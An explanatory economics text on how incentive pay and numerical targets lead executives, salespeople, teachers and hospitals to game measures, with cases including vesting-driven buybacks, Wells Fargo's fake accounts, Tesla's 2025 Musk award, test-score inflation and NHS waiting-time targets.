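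The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity. Returns are annual rates, relative to returns after similar decisions made when less equity was vesting.

| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chance in a quarter | 37.5% | 15.8% |
| Change in that chance, percentage points | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Return in the two quarters around the event | +0.61% | +1.47% |
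| Return in the first year after | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Return in the second year after | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| Return in the third year after | – | −0.73% |
| Return in the fourth year after | – | −0.62% |

For an acquiring company worth $1 billion, the early gain comes to about $7 million and the four later shortfalls add up to about $25 million. Heavier vesting also made a company more likely to write down the value of an acquisition later, an admission that it had paid too much. Together, the write-downs and the lower later returns are much better evidence of harm than a fall in investment, although some other feature of the companies could still have lowered their returns.

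Chief executives also sold their own shares soon after buybacks. Companies often justify buybacks by saying their shares are undervalued, but an executive who believed this would have reason to wait before selling.

Edmans, Fang and Huang illustrate the problem with Bazaarvoice, an American software company that bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. The share price rose above $20, and Bazaarvoice's officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal on competition grounds. It forced Bazaarvoice to give up PowerReviews, and the share price fell below $7. The analysts who covered the company had not expected a lawsuit, but Edmans, Fang and Huang think the executives probably had, because executives had written internally that the purchase would leave them with no other competitors.

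These results don't quite fit Stein's model. In the model, investors allow for earnings inflation in advance, so prices should not rise around a deal and then predictably fall behind. Edmans, Fang and Huang found that prices did follow this pattern, even though companies disclose the information needed to estimate vesting dates. Investors seem to have paid too little attention to that information, which makes short-sighted decisions more profitable for executives than they are in the model.

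Edmans, Fang and Huang found harm from buybacks made when the chief executive had more equity about to vest, but their findings do not imply that buybacks are usually harmful. They cite several studies that found good long-term returns after the average buyback. They also cite Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund (2016), who examined buybacks that companies made to reach analysts' forecasts of earnings per share. A buyback can raise earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. The companies went on to cut jobs and investment, but shareholder value did not fall.

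### Equity pay and earnings manipulation

Executives can also raise reported earnings without changing the business. Suppose customers owe a company $200 million, and its accountants expect 4% of that to go unpaid. If they lower the estimate to 2%, profit rises by $4 million, although no customer has paid any more. Accountants use the term "accruals" for such gaps between reported earnings and cash received. Most are legitimate, but they depend on judgement, and a manager who wants higher earnings can influence that judgement.

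In *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management* (2006), Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon estimated the part of each company's accruals that its normal business could not explain. This part was larger when the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price. In years of high accruals, chief executives exercised unusually many options, and they and other insiders sold large numbers of shares.

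The study shows a correlation, which may arise because boards give more shares to executives in businesses where accruals are hard to estimate. Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew (2006) found no link between equity incentives and accounting fraud. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen suggest that such studies disagree partly because they measured all the equity executives held, including shares they would keep for years. Studies that separated vested from unvested equity found links between vested holdings and misreporting.

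Stricter accounting rules may also have pushed companies towards a more damaging way of inflating earnings. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American financial reporting, researchers found that companies shifted from manipulating accruals, which rely on accounting estimates, to cutting investment and other spending. Manipulating an estimate misleads investors but may leave the business unharmed, while cancelling a good project reduces what the company will later earn.

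### Is short-termism a general problem?

None of this shows that American companies as a whole invest too little. The economist Steven Kaplan pointed out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) that critics had made this accusation for decades. If they had been right from the start, the neglected investment should have reduced profits by then, but profits were near record levels. This makes it hard to believe that short-termism has done enormous damage, although weak competition can also keep profits high, so companies may still have passed up some good projects.

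In *Semiannual Reporting S7-2026-15* (2026), the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation notes that public companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure. The Committee, an American research group with members from finance, business, law and universities, argues that companies would avoid projects this expensive and slow to pay off if pressure for quick results prevented long-term investment.

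The spending does show that investors will support a long-term project when they can see it and believe in it, but Stein's model allows for that. The model predicts cuts where investors cannot see what the company has given up, such as staff training, maintenance or an obscure research project, so spending on a famous technology is a poor test of it.

The vesting studies found modest effects, which are compatible with Kaplan's doubts. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback in a quarter from 37.5% to 38.7%. An effect that small could slightly reduce the value of many companies without showing up in national figures for profits or investment. It would still matter to a board, which can avoid some of the loss by lengthening the vesting period.

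### Would fewer earnings reports help?

American regulators have proposed a different remedy. In September 2025 President Trump recommended ending compulsory quarterly reports, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting companies report every six months instead. The United States had half-yearly reports from 1955 until it made quarterly ones compulsory in 1970, according to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

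The proposal is based partly on concerns about short-termism and partly on cost. The SEC assumed that a fifth of the 5,976 companies affected would switch. Each would save $330,000 a year on three quarterly reports and spend $132,000 on a half-yearly one, for a total saving of about $236 million a year after small paperwork costs. The SEC acknowledged that it could not predict how many companies would switch. Lenders, underwriters and investors may still demand quarterly figures even if the law does not require them.

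Evidence that fewer reports would increase investment is mixed. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) studied American companies that moved to more frequent reports between 1950 and 1970, and found that their investment in fixed assets fell. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that closer monitoring stopped managers from expanding for their own benefit. Kraft and colleagues thought short-termism was the better explanation. As with vesting, the disagreement is over whether the lost investment was worth making.

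Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and Suhas Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal (2021) found no significant rise in capital spending or research at the companies that gave them up. Those companies had chosen to stop, so they may not be typical. Using American and European data, Stephen Hillegeist and colleagues (2026) found that frequent reports made share prices more informative, led managers to pay more attention to those prices when deciding what to invest in, and raised profitability for up to five years.

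The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also cites Stein's model as showing that the frequency of reports does not cause short-termism. In the model, the problem does come from managers' concern for the current share price, and changing the reporting schedule would not change how executives are paid. But the temptation also depends on how strongly the price reacts to each report (λ in the simplified version), and less frequent reports could weaken or strengthen that reaction. In a model that Frank Gigler and colleagues published in 2014, more frequent reports can cause short-termism. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether the SEC's change would reduce short-termism or increase it.

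Many investors dislike the proposal. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from a campaign against the change, reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, surveyed more than 2,500 members and found that about 70% opposed letting companies choose how often to report. These figures measure investors' demand for information but provide little evidence on whether quarterly reports reduce investment. The rule was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. If the SEC adopts the rule, companies could begin half-yearly reporting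 in 2027.

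## What happens when a bonus depends on reaching a set number?

Many bonuses pay nothing below a target and a fixed sum at or above it, whereas a shareholding gains value with every rise in the share price. In the multitask models, distortion comes from what the measure leaves out. A target can distort behaviour even when the measure is accurate, because a result that just reaches the target earns far more than one slightly below it.

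Suppose a company pays a salesperson a $10,000 bonus for any quarter with at least 100 orders. The hundredth order earns the whole bonus, while the ninety-ninth and the hundred-and-first earn nothing. An order counts in the quarter when the customer signs, and the salesperson has some control over that date. They can offer a discount to get a customer to sign early, or reply slowly to delay one who is ready.

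| Position in the first quarter | Orders without shifting (Q1, Q2) | Orders after shifting (Q1, Q2) | Bonuses without shifting | Bonuses after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just short | 95, 110 | 100, 105 | 1 | 2 |
| Far short | 70, 90 | 60, 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Already past | 115, 85 | 100, 100 | 1 | 2 |

The salesperson who is just short pulls five orders forward. The other two hold orders back, one because the first-quarter target is out of reach and the other because the first bonus is already secure. In each case the company pays an extra $10,000 for the same total number of orders. It also pays for any discounts and may lose customers who have to wait. If the company paid $100 an order instead, changing the date of a sale would not change the salesperson's pay.

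If a bonus depends on reaching 100 orders, a salesperson on 97 with a week left has a strong reason to work late, but the bonus gives no such reason to someone on 60 or 105. Whether a quota increases the total amount of work therefore depends partly on how many people are close to reaching it.

### Evidence from company accounts and sales

Paul Healy's *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1985) examined large American companies whose executives earned no bonus below a minimum profit. Some plans also had a maximum, above which extra profit did not increase the bonus. Healy found that executives tended to make accounting choices that raised reported profit when it fell between the two limits and lowered it when it was below the minimum or above the maximum. An executive who has already missed the minimum loses no bonus by recording next year's costs early, and doing so makes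 next year's bonus easier to earn.

Only half of this finding has held up well. Healy classed a company as below the minimum by its reported profit, which already reflected its accounting choices, so companies whose choices had lowered profit for any reason were more likely to fall into that group. Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan (1995) used confidential data on bonus plans and confirmed that executives held profit back at the maximum, but found no sign that they did so below the minimum.

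Sales show a similar pattern. Companies end their financial years in different months, and Paul Oyer used this in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998) to help separate the effect of pay plans from that of Christmas or the weather. Manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year than in the middle, and less at the start. Company totals can't show how much of this came from shifting the timing of orders and how much from working harder before the deadline.

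In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin studied individual deals at a large seller of business software. The salespeople's commission rate rose steeply with their total sales for the quarter, from 2% to 25%, so they earned more by concentrating sales in one quarter than by spreading them over two. Larkin reported that they timed deals to increase their commissions and gave larger discounts when closing a deal that quarter would pay them more. The lower prices cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

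However, Thomas Steenburgh's *Effort or Timing* (2008) studied a company that sold office equipment and found that bonuses for meeting quotas mainly led salespeople to work harder, and rarely to change the timing of orders. The results may differ because the salespeople in Larkin's study had more control over their sales. They negotiated large contracts and could influence both the price and the date.

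Executives' own targets produce bunching, an unusual concentration of results on the favourable side of a threshold. Benjamin Bennett, Carr Bettis, Radhakrishnan Gopalan and Todd Milbourn (2017), in *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance*, compared companies' results with the goals in their executives' pay contracts. Many more companies narrowly beat a goal than narrowly missed it. Without any adjustment, the two numbers should be about equal. The imbalance was greater for earnings goals and when pay depended on a single goal.

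Some of this bunching could come from extra effort or from boards setting goals close to the result they expect. But companies that narrowly beat goals for earnings per share also had lower research spending and unusually high accruals. Harder work alone would not explain the cuts in research, which resemble those found around vesting dates.

### Jensen's proposal for straight-line bonuses

Michael Jensen, who had earlier argued for tying executives' pay more closely to company value, came to think that targets led managers to lie. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), he pointed out that before the year begins, a manager whose bonus depends on meeting the budget has a reason to understate what the division can achieve, so the company loses the honest forecasts it needs for planning. Once the budget is fixed, the manager has the same reasons as the salesperson to move results between periods.

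Jensen proposed that a bonus should rise in a straight line with results, without a minimum, a maximum or a jump at the budgeted figure. The company could still set a budget, but the manager would earn the same for a given result whatever the budget was.

For bonuses to follow a straight line, managers would have to pay the company after a bad enough year. Most would refuse or could not afford it, so bonuses usually stop at zero, and a manager whose results fall below that point again has a reason to save good results for later. The rate must also stay the same from year to year. If a company pays less per order after a good year, its salespeople have a reason to avoid very good years.

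In a 2000 article, Oyer showed that a bonus for reaching a quota may be the least expensive way to motivate employees who cannot pay penalties, because the company does not pay for sales they would have made anyway. Companies have to weigh this saving against losses like those Larkin measured.

Replacing the target with a bonus that rises in a straight line does not improve a bad measure. The bonus in Baker's model already works this way, and it still rewards gaming. A bank that paid $5 for every new account, with no target, would still be paying for accounts nobody wanted.

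### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo set its branch employees demanding targets based on a poor measure, the number of products each household held. For years the bank's slogan was "Eight is great". According to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, managers called the yearly sales plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Targets at that level leave many people just short.

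The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2016 that thousands of Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts without customers' consent to meet sales targets and earn bonuses. They moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active, and used invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking. The bank's analysis identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. A 2017 review covering a longer period raised the total to 3.5 million accounts.

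Employees also delayed opening accounts that customers had requested, according to a lawsuit that the Los Angeles City Attorney filed in 2015. It alleged that they stockpiled applications and opened the accounts in the next reporting period, often on New Year's Day, to do well in a sales drive called "Jump into January". Employees called this "sandbagging". A constant payment per account would have given them no reason to delay.

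Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Department of Justice and the SEC. The Department of Justice found that senior managers in the branch business had known of the sales practices since 2002. The board took back or cancelled more than $130 million of pay from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and the former head of the branches, Carrie Tolstedt. Stumpf also paid a $17.5 million penalty and accepted a lifetime ban from banking.

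Wells Fargo employees were under pressure from bonuses and from the fear of losing their jobs if they missed their targets. The official findings do not separate the two. The bank ended product sales targets in its branches in October 2016, and from 2017 it based bonuses more on customer service and on whether customers used their accounts. In October 2016, the bank opened 44% fewer current accounts than a year earlier. This was probably partly because employees had stopped opening fake accounts and partly because customers who had read about them stayed away.

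### Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk

The largest executive pay award in history also depends on thresholds. On November 6, 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted to grant Elon Musk, the chief executive, up to 423.7 million shares, with about 77% of votes cast in favour. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), which contains the agreement, divides the shares into 12 equal tranches, each about 1% of the company. Musk has until September 2035 to earn them.

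The first tranche requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one of 12 operating milestones, the second requires $2.5 trillion and any two, and so on up to $8.5 trillion and all 12. Four of the milestones concern products. The other eight require adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and certain other costs, of between $50 billion and $400 billion over four quarters.

Musk earns only the rise in each share's price above $334.09, its level on the day of the grant. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 3.95 billion shares in October 2026, so a market value of $2 trillion means a share price of about $506. The first tranche would be worth about $6 billion at that price, but nothing if Tesla's value reached only $1.99 trillion.

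Several terms weaken the incentive to chase a temporary rise. The market value must average at least the required level over both six months and 30 days. Most earned shares vest only after seven and a half or ten years, and Musk generally can't sell them until at least five years after earning them, so their worth depends on the later price. Vehicle and robot deliveries count cumulatively, so there is little to gain from moving a sale between quarters. But a milestone still counts even if the figure falls the day after it is achieved.

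#### What counts as a robot, a robotaxi or a subscription?

The agreement defines the product milestones loosely in places:

- **One million robots.** A "Bot" is any robot or other mobile physical product that uses AI, apart from vehicles. It need not be humanoid, as Tesla's Optimus is, or do any useful work. A robot counts as delivered when control first passes to a third party.
- **One million robotaxis.** These must carry passengers commercially without a human driver in the vehicle, and the number must average a million a day over three months. There is no minimum number of rides.
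- **Ten million driving-software subscriptions.** Tesla sells its software as Full Self-Driving, or FSD, but the definition covers any system with "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". The driver may still have to supervise. The count must average ten million over three months. One-off purchases count and free trials do not, but there is no minimum price.
- **Twenty million vehicles.** The total includes every vehicle since Tesla's first.

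Under these definitions, Tesla might meet the robot milestone by selling a million cheap robot lawnmowers. The buyers could include Musk's other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk’s Tesla compensation totals $158 billion for 2025* reports that Tesla earned $430.1 million in 2025 from sales to xAI, Musk's AI company, and $143.3 million from sales to SpaceX.

The subscription milestone shows how a threshold could make a wasteful decision attractive. Suppose Tesla has 9.5 million subscribers at $100 a month, and halving the price for three months would bring in another 500,000. Over those months, Tesla would collect $1.5 billion from ten million subscribers, instead of $2.85 billion from the original subscribers at full price. If this were the last condition for the first tranche, Musk would gain about $6 billion from a decision that cost Tesla $1.35 billion in revenue. Tesla's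 board has the final say on whether a milestone has been met. It must interpret the terms in good faith and in line with their purpose, so it could refuse to count an obvious trick.

The profit milestones allow similar choices. Adjusted EBITDA does not subtract pay in shares or the declining value of equipment, so Tesla could raise it by paying staff in shares instead of cash, or by buying computers it would otherwise rent.

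From September 2028, Musk can also earn tranches on market value alone, without meeting product milestones, if an event outside Tesla's control, such as a new regulation, substantially hinders its robots, robotaxis or driving software. In that case, the one-year average market value must also meet the target. The exception protects Musk from bad luck, but restrictions on driverless cars are common enough that the board could have to decide whether an ordinary business risk qualifies.

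#### The critics and the board

Critics disagree about whether the targets are too easy or too hard. An unsigned article, *Musk's $1T pay package is full of watered down versions of his own broken promises*, argues that many of them fall short of what Musk had promised. In 2019, he predicted a million robotaxis by the following year. Tesla once aimed to sell 20 million vehicles a year by 2030, while the award requires 20 million over the company's whole history.

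Tully (2025), in *Elon Musk delivered on Tesla’s ‘mission impossible’ goals before*, takes nearly the opposite view, calling the vehicle milestone relatively easy but most of the others so remote that they may discourage Musk. Both criticisms can be right because the milestones vary so much in difficulty. Musk could earn four tranches by meeting the four product milestones and reaching a market value of $3.5 trillion, without meeting any profit milestone. At October 2026's share count, those tranches would be worth about $78 billion.

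The board's main defence is that Musk gains only if shareholders do. Its investor presentation in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) calls each milestone "highly demanding" and notes that even the lowest profit milestone was about three times the $15 billion Tesla earned on that measure in the year to June 2025. It also cites Musk's 2018 award, after which Tesla's market value rose from $59 billion to more than $1 trillion. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, told the New York Times that Musk could deliver world-changing technology if driven by seemingly impossible goals (Ewing, 2025).

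The defence is stronger for the last tranche than for the first. At October 2026's share count, reaching a market value of $8.5 trillion would require the share price to grow by about 20% a year for the full ten years. Reaching $2 trillion would require only about 4% a year, a poor return for shareholders. Musk already owned a large part of the company before the 2018 award, so the growth that followed is weak evidence that the award caused it.

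The same is true now. Tully puts Musk's holding at about 13% in September 2025, so a $500 billion rise in Tesla's value brings him $65 billion, many times what the first tranche adds. The extra votes may matter more to him than the money. He had said publicly that influence over Tesla was critically important for developing AI there, and the award lets him vote shares as soon as he earns them, years before they vest.

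#### Progress by October 2026

Tesla reached none of the targets in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Musk therefore received nothing that year, although accounting rules led Tesla to report pay of $158 billion. That figure included the full estimated value of the new award and an interim award that Musk gave up in April 2026.

The table compares the lowest requirements with the latest figures. *Tesla Speeds Up Its Break with the “Old Story”* (Su Yang, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results, gives the number of subscriptions, the robotaxi distance and the share price used to calculate the market value. The vehicle total is the 9.7 million that Tesla had counted by mid-2026 plus the 486,532 third-quarter deliveries reported in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026).

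| Measure | Lowest requirement | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $2 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Vehicles delivered | 20 million | About 10.2 million |
| Active FSD subscriptions | 10 million | 1.74 million |
| Robots delivered | 1 million | Outside deliveries expected in 2027 |
| Robotaxis in service | 1 million | About 2 million driverless miles in total |
| Adjusted EBITDA over four quarters | $50 billion | About $15 billion (year to June 2025) |

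The robotaxi total comes to two miles for each of the million cars the milestone requires. Robots are further behind, but Guo Yue (2026), in *Tesla's Profit Plunges 40%*, reports that Tesla hopes to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, which would be a million a year. Profit needs to rise, but Lambert reports that third-quarter operating income was 56% lower than a year earlier, as spending on AI and Optimus rose.

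Tesla can meet the vehicle milestone without increasing sales. It delivered about 1.74 million vehicles in the year to September 2026, and at that rate it would reach 20 million in 2032. Even if sales fell by more than a third, Tesla would still reach the milestone before the award expires, so the first tranche depends mainly on reaching a $2 trillion market value.

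## Do targets in schools, hospitals, workplaces and research produce real gains?

Studies of schools and hospitals offer better evidence than studies of company pay on whether a rise in a measure reflects a real gain, because researchers can often compare it with a second measure of the same outcome that nobody had a reason to push up.

### How to detect an inflated score

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the quality it is supposed to measure. A short maths test can have high construct validity if its questions represent the whole course. Suppose a course teaches 200 skills and the test covers 40 of them. A pupil who has mastered 120 skills, or 60% of the course, should score about 60%. The teacher then works out from past papers which 40 skills are tested, and teaches the pupil the 16 they haven't mastered. The pupil's score rises to 100%, but they have mastered only 136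 skills, or 68% of the course. Of the 40-point rise, 8 points reflect learning and 32 are score inflation.

The reward has lowered the test's construct validity even though its questions have not changed, as Campbell warned it would. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) credits Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that evidence that a test was valid when little depended on its scores is not enough to justify using it to judge schools.

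Researchers estimate inflation with an audit measure, a second measure of the same outcome that carries no reward. They subtract the rise on the audit measure from the rise on the rewarded one. A test of 40 other skills, picked at random from the whole course, would put the pupil at about 68%, a rise of 8 points. The pupil's score on the rewarded test rose 40 points, so the estimated inflation is 32 points. Real tests have different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

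### Kentucky's state test

Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). The state paid cash rewards to schools whose scores rose enough and could intervene in schools whose scores fell. The audit measure was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state and which carries no rewards or penalties for schools.

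Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared Kentucky's gains on KIRIS, the state test, with its gains on NAEP in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' maths scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on KIRIS but by only 0.17 on NAEP. The difference of 0.44, or 72% of the gain that the state reported, is an estimate of score inflation. Maths scores also rose nationally over those years, so Kentucky's rewards may not have caused all of the 0.17 gain on NAEP. In reading, fourth-graders gained 0.76 standard deviations on KIRIS in two years and nothing on NAEP.

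The subtraction gives only a rough estimate of inflation. Kentucky had designed KIRIS around its own new curriculum, so some of the gap could be real learning that NAEP did not test, and pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Still, teachers' own accounts point to inflation. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Brian Stecher and Barron also found misallocation. Teachers spent more time on science in fourth grade, when Kentucky tested science, and more on maths in fifth, when it tested maths.

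An earlier experiment by Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues (1991) largely avoids the problem of comparing different tests. A school district had switched from one commercial test to another. Scores fell sharply in the first year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers became familiar with the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who did about as badly on it as earlier pupils had done on the new test when it was first introduced. Familiarity with the test in use had raised the scores.

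*Source of Lake Wobegon*, which criticizes this research, calls the evidence less than abundant and objects that the 1991 experiment used an unnamed district and unnamed tests. It also objects to the researchers ruling out deliberate cheating as a cause of inflated scores. This is mainly a dispute about how scores become inflated, and it doesn't account for the Kentucky comparison, which used two well-known tests and found a large gap.

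The gap had political consequences. According to Education Week (1998), a draft report to Kentucky's lawmakers recommended that teachers wait at least two more years for their promised rewards. The state replaced KIRIS that year. Kentucky was not unusual, as Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests (*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*).

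Some gains hold up when checked against a separate test. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) studied No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law that penalised schools for missing test-score targets. They compared states that already had similar policies with states that had none, using scores from NAEP, a national test, instead of the states' own tests. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, a substantial gain. They found no improvement in fourth-grade reading.

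### Chicago: real effort, strategic choices and cheating

In 1996 Chicago began to require pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score in maths and reading before they could move up, and put schools with too many low scorers on probation. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that scores on the city's test then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils made no such gain on a state test that carried no penalties. Jacob's question-by-question comparison suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder on the day.

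Schools also changed which pupils counted, by placing more in special education and holding some back before the policy required it. They shifted effort away from science and social studies. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010) found that teachers concentrated on pupils close to the pass mark and gave less attention to those far above or below it. Ho and Polikoff call this triage, and the incentive is the same as the salesperson's on 97 orders.

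Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, detected such cheating from two signs. Scores in a class jumped one year and fell back the next, when the pupils had a different teacher, and the answer sheets showed unlikely patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to hard questions. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and found that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. When Chicago later retested some classes under close supervision, those the method had flagged lost much of their earlier gain. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* also describes the retesting.

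Cheating on this scale probably does not explain most of Chicago's rise. If it raised scores by one standard deviation in 5% of classes, the city's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. But 5% is a lower bound, and schools can also raise scores in subtler ways. David Figlio and Joshua Winicki (2005) found that school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on the days of important tests.

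### Two trials of bonuses for teachers

Chicago changed its policy for every school at once, so Jacob had to compare it with other cities. Two later experiments chose by lottery which schools' teachers could earn a reward, which makes it much easier to tell what the reward caused. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports the trial in western Kenya, and *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports the one in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The table gives gains after two years, in standard deviations, relative to schools without rewards.

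| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools offered rewards | 50 | 200 |
| Reward | Gifts such as suits and tea sets, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, for teachers at the winning schools | Cash, averaging about 3% of a year's salary |
| Gain on rewarded tests | 0.14 | 0.27 in maths, 0.17 in language |
| Gain on unrewarded tests | −0.02 | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |
| Teachers absent on a given day | About 20%, unchanged | About 25%, unchanged |

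#### Kenya

The Kenyan prizes depended on a school's average score in the government's district exams. To stop schools from getting rid of weak pupils, the formula gave very low marks to any enrolled pupil who missed an exam. By the second year, program schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on this formula, a larger lead than on the exams themselves.

Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from turnout. Pupils who sat the exams scored an average of 38 marks out of 100, while the formula credited an absent pupil with about 13, so each extra pupil who turned up added about 25 marks. The program raised turnout by seven pupils in every hundred, which added about 1.8 marks to the school average. The 59% of pupils who sat the exams also scored about 1.7 marks more, which added another 1.0. The dropout rate didn't change, so schools had persuaded more enrolled pupils to take an exam without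 keeping more of them in school.

As an audit measure, Glewwe and colleagues also gave pupils a separate exam unconnected to the prizes, and found no gain on it in the second year. Pupils in program schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, probably because teachers had told them never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but set no more homework. A year after the prizes ended, program schools no longer had a lead on the prize formula.

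The result is less conclusive than it looks because the estimates are imprecise and the gap between the rewarded and unrewarded exams is not statistically significant. A moderate improvement in learning could have gone undetected. The evidence on turnout and teachers' behavior is firmer than the comparison of exam scores.

#### India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman designed their bonus to avoid known kinds of gaming. In the first year, a teacher received 500 rupees for each percentage point that pupils' average score rose beyond the first five. A gain of 12 points earned 500 × (12 − 5) = 3,500 rupees, nearly half a typical monthly salary of 8,000. Every pupil's gain counted towards the bonus, so teachers had little reason to focus on some pupils and neglect others.

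Other rules prevented specific ways of gaming the targets. In the second year, a pupil who missed the final test counted as having lost five points, and no pupil who took it could count as having lost more than that, so a teacher could never gain by keeping a weak pupil at home. A class that did worse did not get an easier target the next year. Outside teams of five ran the tests in each school, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers elsewhere the same day. They still caught two cases of cheating in the second year.

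The gains in science and social studies show that teachers did not neglect unrewarded subjects to earn the bonus. These gains don't rule out inflated scores in maths and language, which had no separate audit test. To address this, Muralidharan and Sundararaman included questions that tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools improved about as much on these as on textbook-style questions, and about as much on new questions as on repeated ones. Better reading and maths seem to explain the progress in the other subjects, since pupils who improved most in language also tended to do better in science and social studies.

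Glewwe and colleagues were cautious about these results because some questions were multiple-choice and exam technique could carry over from one subject to another. They suggested that later results would show whether the gains were real. In a 2012 follow-up, Muralidharan found that pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.52 ahead in science. Exam technique is unlikely to explain gains that large.

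Bonuses also produced larger gains than ordinary funding that cost at least as much. In the same experiment, the bonus schools gained 0.22 standard deviations over two years, while schools that received an extra teacher or a cash grant gained 0.09.

#### Why the results differed

The size of the reward doesn't obviously explain the difference, since 3% of a year's salary is about 36% of a month's. Kenya's prizes went to whole schools, which weakens each teacher's incentive. In India, bonuses for individual teachers produced a gain of 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for bonuses shared across a school. But even India's shared bonuses seem to have done more than Kenya's prizes. Kenya's program was also explicitly temporary, which gave teachers less reason to work toward long-term learning.

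Muralidharan and Sundararaman use the multitask model to argue that bonuses succeeded in India because teachers were doing little useful work that the bonus didn't reward, so there was little for it to displace. A quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching when inspectors arrived. Preparing for exams may also be close to the best teaching available in Indian schools, so a shift towards it does little harm. However, Kenya's schools had similar problems with absence, so low effort alone cannot be enough for bonuses to succeed.

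American teachers have responded less. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee that found no effect on pupils' learning, although the Tennessee trial offered teachers up to $15,000 a year. Lam Pham, Tuan Nguyen and Matthew Springer (2021) combined 37 mostly American studies of merit pay for teachers and found an average gain of 0.04 standard deviations in test scores. A typical scheme therefore has a small effect even on the measure it rewards.

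### Hospital waiting times in England

Around 2000, patients in England's National Health Service often waited more than a year for planned operations. The government set maximum waits and tightened them in stages, from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. It also published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital, and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs.

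*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) described large improvements in the official figures and many ways hospitals and ambulance services had gamed them. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some services, a suspiciously large number of recorded response times fell just inside eight minutes, and about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Services also differed widely in which calls they classed as life-threatening. Emergency departments had to treat and discharge or admit patients within four hours of arrival, so some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready for the four hours to start.

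In the most serious case, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

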